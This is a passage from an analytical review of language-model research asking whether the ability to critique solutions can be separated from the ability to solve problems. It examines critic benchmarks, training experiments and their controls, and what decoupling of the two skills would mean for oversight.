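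The main reply to *Safetywashing* is that a correlation describes current training methods, not what other methods could do. Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They recommend rechecking the correlations as developers introduce new training techniques, and say that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

One of Ren and colleagues' own examples supports the reply. More capable models tend to have more knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 in absolute value. Yet Ren and colleagues see the benchmark for this knowledge as a useful way to test methods for removing it, such as unlearning. Researchers can't tell from the correlation whether unlearning works; they have to apply it and measure what the model has lost.

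Another reply is that researchers can hold general capability roughly fixed by comparing critics built on the same base model. Ren and colleagues doubt that norms of controlling for capability last. In early work on how image-recognition systems cope with corrupted pictures, researchers proposed scores that controlled for capability, but later work returned to scores that didn't. That history is a good reason to publish a solving score alongside every critique score, but it isn't evidence about whether the skills can be separated.

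### What one well-measured exception can show

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when a patient loses one ability and keeps another. After a brain injury, some people can still read but can no longer write, while others can write but can't read what they have written. The first group alone shows a single dissociation, which could just mean that writing is harder and so suffers first from any damage. A difference in difficulty can't explain both groups, which together form a double dissociation.

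In the invented table of five models near the start, model D is the better solver and model C is the better critic. If both scores depended only on one ability and rose with it, the model with more of that ability would score higher on both tests. So unless the crossover is due to noise, at least two factors affect the scores. The skills could still have a lot in common, because C and D could differ in their specific parts and still owe most of their scores to G.

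One clear counterexample would refute the claim that strong critique always requires equally strong solving. A high correlation can't settle that claim, because even an r of 0.9 is compatible with many counterexamples or none. Exceptions are also easier to measure well. The precision of r depends on the number of independent models, which is hard to increase, while the precision of one model's scores depends on the number of problems, which researchers can increase more easily. If two models each judge 400 different solutions, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 7 percentage points between them. With 4,000 solutions each, that gap falls to about 2 points.

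Researchers usually find exceptions by looking for the largest residual, but some model is always furthest from the line. In causal model A or B, the typical residual is about 7 points, and the highest of 15 models would be about 12 points above the line by chance. Confirming an exception therefore requires a second test on new problems, more than one prompt, and separate rates for accepting right solutions and rejecting wrong ones.

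The best-known candidate on CriticBench fails the last check. With worked examples, Phi-2 solved slightly more questions than Vicuna-33b (45.2% against 42.3%) but scored 26 points lower on critique. When the researchers asked for only a verdict, Phi-2 scored 15 points higher than Vicuna-33b.

Overseers would prefer the opposite exception, a model that critiques much better than it solves. CriticBench's two trained critics, Auto-J and UltraCM, are candidates. They scored 65.3 and 61.1 on critique, while GPT-3.5 scored 51.4 when asked to reason before judging. But without their solving scores or separate critique results for right and wrong solutions, we can't tell whether they are strong critics and weak solvers or just tend to call solutions wrong.

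## What happens to one skill when the other is trained?

Training models to critique makes them better at it, sometimes by a wide margin. Their problem-solving often seems to improve too, although few studies measure it well enough to be sure. In the clearest case of one skill improving without the other, a small model learned to recognize correct answers to an artificial graph puzzle almost perfectly but never produced one. Training models to solve problems has had mixed effects on critique.

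### What a clean test needs

To tell whether training one skill raises, lowers or doesn't affect the other, researchers need to measure both in the same model before and after training. The critique test should use fixed solutions from other models, because in self-critique the solutions change as the model gets better at solving.

Experiments that train one skill and measure the other need a control: a copy of the same starting model trained with equal compute on other data, such as worked solutions to the same problems. Suppose critique training raises a model's critique score from 40 to 60 and its solving score from 50 to 55. If the control's critique score rises from 40 to 45 and its solving score from 50 to 55, then critique practice wasn't necessary for the solving gain, and it accounts for only 15 of the 20 points gained on critique.

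The last requirement is to test general capability outside the training domain. If a critic trained on mathematics also gets better at chemistry and at following instructions, its general capability has probably risen, rather than the critique-specific gain that causal model A allows for. A drop outside the domain also matters, because damage to the rest of the model could cancel out a real gain in solving and leave the solving score flat.

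### Better critics without solving scores

ProcessBench reports the largest gain in critique, with training on PRM800K raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's score from 19.9 to 56.5. The trained model scored higher than the prompted 72-billion-parameter version (45.5) and came within 5 points of the general Qwen2.5-72B.

The training data seems to matter a lot. Five process reward models from other groups scored between 26.6 and 42.1 on the same test. Zheng and colleagues think this casts doubt on automatic methods for generating training labels.

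Some of the 37-point gain may not come from better checking of mathematics. The Qwen2.5-Math models may have had trouble following the critic's instructions, which a model that only outputs a score for each step doesn't need to follow. PRM800K also uses problems from MATH, one of the four sources of ProcessBench problems. The larger problem is that the trained model can't write answers, so it has no solving score. The comparison also lacks a control model trained on other data with the same compute.

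CriticBench's two trained critics, Auto-J (65.3) and UltraCM (61.1), have no solving scores either. Each has 13 billion parameters. Both beat GPT-3.5 when it was given worked examples (59.9), but not when it was asked only for a verdict (69.9). Lin and colleagues take the first comparison as proof that critique training works.

A fairer comparison is with Llama-2-13b chat, a general model of the same size, which scored 42.9 when it reasoned before judging. Auto-J scored 22 points higher, a large enough gap to suggest a real effect. However, a critic could match Auto-J's score by rejecting 89% of the responses at random, or UltraCM's by rejecting 75% at random.

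In a later study, *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) started from a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, and trained it on its own critiques. In their method, SCRIT, the model is given a correct reference solution to a problem, critiques another solution to the same problem, and writes a correction. It then checks the correction without the reference. The researchers discarded the nearly half of critiques whose corrections failed this check and trained the model on 170,000 of the rest.

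On RealCritic, which the same team built, the model's correction score rose from 39.7 to 50.0 when all the given solutions were wrong, and from 57.7 to 62.1 when half were right. Its average score for locating errors across ProcessBench and a test set from PRM800K rose from 37.8 to 45.0.

Both measures depend partly on solving. In this study, the model got credit for locating an error only if it also corrected the solution, although the location could be off by one step. The training examples included corrections with final answers, so the model practiced solving as well as critique. Tang and colleagues don't report a score for solving alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is in critique.

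As a control, the SCRIT study trained another copy of the model on critiques of the same problems and solutions that the model had written without seeing a correct solution. Averaged over three settings, this copy's correction score rose from 53.0 to 55.1, compared with 58.3 for SCRIT, and its error location score hardly changed. So the gain depended more on what the critiques contained than on practice at writing them. SCRIT's critiques contained information from correct solutions, which could also help a model solve problems.

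Training on mathematical critiques also raised the correction score on science questions, from 52.8 to 61.4. A higher correction score doesn't show whether solving, critique or general capability improved.

### Learning to solve from critiques

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained three 7-billion-parameter models to write critiques, then tested them on answering new questions without critiquing anything. They took 50,000 questions with answers, about two-thirds of them mathematical, from educational websites. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, judging 44% of the answers wrong, and the models learned to reproduce these critiques.

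For comparison, the researchers trained copies of each model on the same number of ordinary answers. One copy learned from the original answers, one from answers GPT-4o had approved, and one from answers GPT-4o had written. The table gives average solving scores on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Best copy trained on answers | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
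| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques improved problem-solving in all three models more than training on answers did. Critiques tend to be longer than answers, so training on the same number of examples usually takes more compute. But when Wang and colleagues used only critiques about as long as the answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2, almost 5 points above the best copy of the model trained on answers.

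The gains also went beyond mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 31.0 to 39.4 on graduate-level science questions and from 4.79 to 6.49 on MT-Bench, where the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers scored 5.38. These gains look more like a rise in general capability than a transfer from one mathematical skill to another.

These were base models, which had not yet learned to answer questions as an assistant does. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice at writing complete answers. The copies trained on ordinary answers got that practice too, so it shouldn't explain the whole difference between them and the copies trained on critiques.

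A more likely reason for the difference is that the critiques taught solving directly. GPT-4o is stronger than any of the three models, and it suggested improvements in its critiques as well as pointing out flaws. A model that learns to write "this step should give 152" is learning some mathematics as well as how to check. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.0 instead of 57.1. Training on critiques that identify the wrong step without explaining how to fix it would show whether checking itself helps.

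The study doesn't show whether the models became better critics, because the researchers didn't score critique ability before and after training. They also had models critique and revise their own answers, which worked worse than answering directly. The models missed real errors and objected to correct solutions. So a model can learn a good deal about solving problems from critiques and still be an unreliable critic of its own work.

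### Rewarding answers or verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a clean test in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. One copy of each model was rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. Another copy also wrote solutions, but was rewarded only for correctly judging whether those solutions were right.

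Both copies trained for 1,000 steps with the same batch size. The verdict training used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't gain an advantage by always accepting or always rejecting. This training excluded problems on which every attempt had failed. The researchers then tested problem-solving on six sets of mathematics problems and verdict accuracy on solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

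| Qwen2.5 model | Solving, after answer training | Solving, after verdict training | Verdicts, before training | Verdicts, after answer training | Verdicts, after verdict training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models rewarded only for verdicts solved problems about as well as models rewarded for answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to check improves solving but learning to solve doesn't improve checking, so the transfer is mainly one-way.

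The results from the two smaller models support this. In the largest model, though, answer training raised verdict accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as verdict training did (5.0 points). With three models from one family, it's hard to know whether the one-way pattern disappears as models grow or whether these differences are noise. The study also reports plain verdict accuracy, which can change just because a model becomes more willing to accept solutions.

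The evidence that verdict training improves solving is also incomplete. The table of solving scores leaves out the untrained models, so it shows that verdict training matches answer training but doesn't show how much either one improved solving. For the smallest model, however, the training curves do show solving improving during verdict training.

In another experiment with that model, the researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. Verdict training raised this majority-vote score by about 2 points over the untrained model, averaged over four problem sets, while answer training raised it by 0.3. Majority voting can miss progress, because a model can improve on single attempts by giving its usual answer more consistently, which doesn't change the result of the vote. Still, the 2-point gain is much smaller than the 17 points the same model gained on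 verdicts, so the two skills are at least partly decoupled.

Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in the reasoning for 1,545 problems and had models continue from there. The model with verdict training recovered and reached the right answer more often than both the untrained model and the one with answer training. This fits the reverse of causal model B, in which critique ability improves problem-solving because the solver checks its work along the way.

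The 7-billion-parameter model also wrote shorter solutions after verdict training, averaging 1,152 tokens compared with 4,458 after answer training. The researchers think that better checking lets a model avoid pointless rechecking. Answer training may instead have taught the model to write at length, while verdict training mostly didn't change how it solves problems.

Transfer may also depend on the training method. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model learned by imitation to judge other models' solutions. Its own solutions became shorter, but its accuracy sometimes dropped slightly.

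This study meets the clean-test requirement for a control fairly well, although training models for the same number of steps doesn't use quite the same compute when some produce much longer outputs. It measures critique ability before and after training, but does this only partly for solving ability. All its tests are in mathematics, so we don't know whether general capability changed too.

### A critic that never learned to solve

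Improving at critique doesn't have to improve solving, at least in principle. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved this for critics that score an answer by how much more likely training has made the model to write it:

score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Suppose a model has a one in a billion chance of writing a correct answer to some problem. Training makes every correct answer 10 times as likely and leaves the wrong ones almost unchanged. Because ln 10 is about 2.3, every correct answer now scores about 2.3β higher than every wrong one, where β is a fixed positive number. The model therefore ranks answers perfectly, but its chance of writing a correct one is still one in 100 million.

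Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to judge Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes can be very hard to find but are easy to check, since a critic only has to confirm that each pair of neighboring points on the route is connected. The model learned from pairs of correct and incorrect routes, and on new networks it scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of pairs. But it never produced a correct route itself, even for the networks it had seen in training.

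Unlike the process reward model on ProcessBench, this critic could still write text, so its weakness at solving problems isn't only due to a missing output layer. This is the best evidence so far that training can produce a very good critic that isn't a good solver.

The result may not carry over to problems that a model can already solve some of the time. If the model starts with a 50% chance of a correct answer, making correct answers 10 times as likely relative to wrong ones raises the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, a success rate of about 91%. So for this kind of critic, the same training that barely helps on problems the model almost never solves would make the model much better at solving moderately hard ones. Most of the mathematics benchmarks in studies of critique contain many moderately hard problems.

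The task was also narrower than most oversight, because the critic chose between two routes and gave no reasons. An overseer that has to explain what is wrong with an argument will probably need more of a solver's knowledge.

### Reasoning training and its effect on critique

Lu and colleagues studied how critique ability changes when developers train models to reason, by comparing Alibaba's Qwen base models with their post-trained versions. After post-training, average solving scores were 8.2 points higher for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 points higher for Qwen3.

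The post-trained models had smaller verifier gains than the base models when judging their own solutions. They rejected fewer correct solutions but accepted more wrong ones. Both Qwen generations, especially Qwen3, became more useful critics of solutions from other model families.

The smaller gains in self-critique don't necessarily mean that the models got worse at checking. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 40% of the time, the verifier gain is 14.5 points. If training raises the solver to 75%, the gain falls to 9.4 points, although both of the critic's acceptance rates are unchanged. The rise in wrong solutions accepted is better evidence of a decline, but a stronger solver's remaining errors are harder to spot.

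The improvement on other families' solutions is more relevant to oversight, but the comparison somewhat favors the post-trained critics because Lu and colleagues count base and post-trained models as separate families. A post-trained Qwen3 critic judges solutions from the weaker Qwen3 base models, which have more room to improve, while a Qwen3 base model judges solutions from the stronger post-trained versions.

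The study measured both skills in both versions across nine datasets, but it also had no control to separate the effect of learning to solve from everything else that Alibaba changed. Post-training usually combines many kinds of data and teaches a model to follow instructions, which helps a critic even if it learns nothing new about mathematics. When Chen and colleagues trained on solving alone, the effect on judging another model's work ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 4.4. The larger improvement in Qwen3 may therefore owe a lot to other parts of its training.

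### Recognizing facts before recalling them

The two skills could also separate because a model learns one before the other. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this in *The Future of Facts* with 150 invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences that stated these facts. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could answer questions such as "What is the cure?", accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones.

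All eight models learned to check the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could judge answers reliably while its own were nearly always wrong. The gap mostly closed with more training, although in one of the smallest models it never fully closed. The training loss, which developers usually use to track progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

A model could learn to check answers before it learns to produce them, even if both skills use the same memory. Suppose a model has seen a fact a few times and now assigns the right name 10 times the probability of each of 999 others. If it picks names in proportion to these probabilities, it will produce the right one only about 1% of the time. But comparing probabilities would easily distinguish the right name from any given wrong one. In the tests by Davidson and colleagues, the critic had an easier task in this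 sense, since accepting or rejecting at random would be right half the time.

The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models. When the researchers instead taught the models a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. So a skill that survives further training isn't always an advantage for a critic, because the critic may keep approving outdated information.

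Current commercial models show a similar gap on real facts that are rare in their training data. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

The results suggest that a developer could separate the two skills by stopping training when a model can check facts but not yet state them. This separation would be fragile, because the sentences that taught the models to check facts also taught them to recall those facts, and more of the same training removed the gap. The study tracked both skills as they developed from the same data and never trained checking by itself, so it shows when each skill developed but not whether training one changes the other.

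The study also doesn't show whether its findings apply to multi-step reasoning, because Davidson and colleagues deliberately used facts that take a single step to recall. A critic of a long proof has to follow many steps, some of which may be new to it, and finding the conclusion vaguely familiar won't reveal a false step in the middle. Checking might still develop before solving in mathematics, but the smaller Qwen models that learned to solve without getting better at checking suggest that the order varies.

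### What would count as decoupling?

When people say that a critic isn't a solver, they may mean that it can't write solutions, that its solving score hasn't risen, or that it has no hidden solving ability that more training could bring out.

Being unable to write solutions is the easiest result to achieve and the least informative. The process reward model trained on PRM800K has lost its text output, but the rest of the network remains. Someone with access to the weights could restore the original output layer or train a new one, and then measure how well the model solves problems. Until someone does, we can't tell from its critique score whether its solving ability rose, fell or stayed the same. A critic like this can also help produce solutions by picking the answer it scores highest from several that another model writes.

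A solving score that doesn't rise is better evidence, provided that a control and a test outside the domain rule out other explanations. The Hamiltonian cycle critic comes closest to this standard, at least on its own puzzle. But a low score doesn't always mean low ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 37.8 to 57.1 after about an hour of critique training on eight processors. The model probably already knew much of the mathematics and needed practice using it, since an hour is little time to learn that much. A critic could also have solving ability that its score doesn't show.

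To look for hidden problem-solving ability, researchers could give the trained critic and a copy of the original model the same brief training in problem-solving. If the critic learned faster or reached a higher score, critique training must have improved its problem-solving in a way that the first test missed. If both improved equally, there would be good reason to think that critique training had not affected this ability.

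Chen and colleagues gave models 400 steps of verdict training followed by 600 steps of answer training, and compared them with models trained on answers for all 1,000 steps. The smallest model's average solving score was 21.6 with verdict training and 20.2 without it. The scores were 29.1 and 28.5 for the middle model, and 38.7 and 38.9 for the largest. Verdict training was therefore about as good a preparation for solving as the answer training it replaced. This counts against decoupling of the two skills, unless 600 steps of answer training alone would have produced the same scores. Testing models given only those 600 steps would show whether they would.

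Wang and colleagues also trained a model on critiques and then on 50,000 worked solutions. It scored 51.6, compared with 49.7 for a model trained on the solutions alone. This isn't strong evidence of hidden solving ability, because the difference is small and the model trained on both had twice as many training examples. The model trained only on critiques scored highest, at 57.1. Further training on solutions can evidently lower a solving score, so researchers should test recovery with more than one kind of solving data before concluding that a critic has no solving ability to recover.
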